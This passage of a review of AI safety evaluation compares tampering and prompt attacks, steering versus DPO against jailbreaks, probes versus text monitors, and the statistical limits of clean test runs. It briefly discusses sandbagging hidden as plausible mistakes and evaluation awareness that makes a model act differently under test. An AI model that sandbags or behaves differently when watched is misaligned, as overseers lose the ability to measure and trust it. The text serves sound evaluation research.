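These are good empirical results, but neither kind proves a bound. If prompts always succeeded 10 percentage points more often than tampering did, the correlation would be perfect and an auditor could predict prompt success exactly, but the tampering score would always be too low to serve as a maximum. Fine-tuning scores came closer to a maximum, but attacks exceeded them in one case in the first set and five in the private set. A proof would have to rule out such exceptions for every attack in a stated class, including untried ones.

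The 65 models also provide less evidence than 65 independent models would, because they all come from one Llama model and most are successive versions from the same training runs. When Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts, but they found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and prompt attacks.

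Tampering tests can also lead to unnecessary caution, because they can make a model that resists users' prompts look unsafe. Steering did this with the retrained Llama model that withstood Mishra and colleagues' simple prompt attack. The developer of a closed model has to decide how much of this caution to accept.

### Internal and text-based safeguards on the same data

Internal access might also help prevent or catch harmful answers once a model is in use. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compares three steering methods with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model's weights to favour the better of two answers. All four methods used the same safety data. The table shows averages over three models, including how often one jailbreak worked before and after further fine-tuning on harmless instructions.

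| Safeguard | Jailbreak success | After further training | Harmless requests refused, before further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 41.1% | 73.5% | 20.5% |
| DPO | 2.7% | 43.6% | 27.7% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 40.7% | 73.9% | 21.7% |
| Probe-based steering | 40.9% | 73.5% | 20.3% |
| Flow-based steering | 30.8% | 60.2% | 28.1% |

DPO was far better at the start, and two of the three steering methods did almost nothing. Harmless further training then removed much of DPO's benefit, so a developer would have to test the model again after every update. Flow-based steering, the strongest of the three, could match or beat DPO when only a small amount of carefully chosen data was available. In the main comparison, it refused slightly more harmless requests.

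Guan and colleagues compared probes with text monitors, which are separate language models that read the conversation. On complete answers from Qwen2.5-32B, the best text monitor had an AUROC of 0.996 and the best probe 0.982. The gap widened when they chose thresholds meant to give false alarms on 5% of safe answers. The text monitor caught 96.8% of harmful answers with false alarms on 5.6% of safe ones, while the probe caught 98.6% but with false alarms on 19.0%.

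While the model was still writing its answer, a probe that averaged over recent tokens caught 91.3% of harmful answers and raised a false alarm on 1.7% of safe ones. The text monitor caught 94.8% and raised a false alarm on 5.8%, and its alarms usually came earlier. However, it needed about 760,000 times as much extra computation, because the probe reuses activations the model has already computed.

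Probes can also support methods that train the weights. Guan and colleagues used one to block harmful answers from a 14-billion-parameter model that had lost much of the benefit of its DPO training. The average success rate of two jailbreaks fell from 50.0% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. The attackers didn't adapt their prompts to the probe, and Guan and colleagues warn against using the results to certify any model as safe.

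Text monitors did better here, whereas probes gave the blue team its best evidence against Cedar. A likely reason is that a reader can find the harm in the text of a harmful answer. A sandbagged answer may contain only a plausible mistake, in which case any evidence of intent has to come from outside the text.

### When a state is readable but not controllable

A probe's accuracy is also a poor guide to whether editing what it reads will make a model safer. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied two models that process images and text, using cases in which an image and a caption are harmless separately but harmful together.

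In one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, a probe identified the type of content with about 88% accuracy, even on groups of examples it hadn't seen in training. But it gave nearly the same average probability of this hidden harm with the image (0.812) as without it (0.824). The probe apparently relied on the text, so its accuracy was no evidence that the model represented the combination of text and image.

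Park and colleagues then held selected sparse autoencoder features at fixed values and checked how a classifier classified the edited state. In LlavaGuard, a model built to judge whether images are safe, fixing four to eight features removed the signal for hidden harm without disturbing harmless examples. Fixing only one feature, or too many, made harmless examples look harmful to the classifier. In Qwen3.5, they found no setting that removed the signal without disturbing harmless examples.

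Even LlavaGuard's internal result carried over poorly to its answers. When Park and colleagues applied a related edit while the model generated its answers, the share judged harmful fell from 95.5% to 92.0% with one language model as judge and from 91.0% to 83.5% with another. This edit was weaker than the one in the internal test, which may explain part of the gap. LlavaGuard and the model compared with it were built for different purposes, so the contrast between them doesn't show what makes a model controllable. Park and colleagues call their measurements a profile of the model and say explicitly that they are not a safety certificate.

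### What 1,000 clean tests establish

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each independent test. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper limit on p, set this chance to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 1,000, the limit is 0.299%. A model that failed more often than this would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. The limit is about 3/n, so running ten times as many tests makes it about ten times lower.

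A limit of 0.3% still allows about 3,000 failures in a million queries. Much lower rates are hard to establish by testing. A model that fails once in 1,000 queries has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests, and ruling out failure rates above one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure. Cheng and colleagues' sample-size formula is based on similar reasoning but requires more tests because it covers every category of output, not only failures.

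The tests also have to be independent. If an auditor samples ten answers to each of 100 prompts, she has 1,000 answers but may have learned about only 100 cases. If each prompt always leads to the same result, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3%, not 0.3%. Even with 1,000 independent answers, the limit rises from 0.3% to about 0.37% if the judge misses one failure in five at random.

The largest assumption is that deployment resembles the test. Let q be the share of deployment queries of a kind that the tests left out. The tests say nothing about these queries, which might all fail, so the overall limit becomes

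0.003(1 − q) + q.

If only 1% of queries are of the untested kind, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 1.3%, or 13,000 failures in a million queries. Evaluation awareness can make this gap between tests and deployment much larger.

The same arithmetic applies to steered tests, which are meant to close that gap. If an auditor suppresses evaluation awareness and sees no misbehaviour in 1,000 runs, she can be 95% confident that the steered model misbehaves at most 0.3% of the time at that setting, in scenarios drawn the same way. If she divides the runs among 20 combinations of vector and strength, each gets only 50, and the limit for any one setting rises to 5.8% even if she sees no misbehaviour. To be 95% confident in all 20 limits at once, she must raise each to about 11%.

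More steered runs can't extend the result to the unedited model. If the steered and unedited models' failure rates might differ by up to d, the upper limit on the unedited model's rate is 0.3% plus d. If d is 2 percentage points, that limit is 2.3%, or 23,000 failures in a million. Steered runs can't measure d, because it depends on how the unedited model behaves in deployment.
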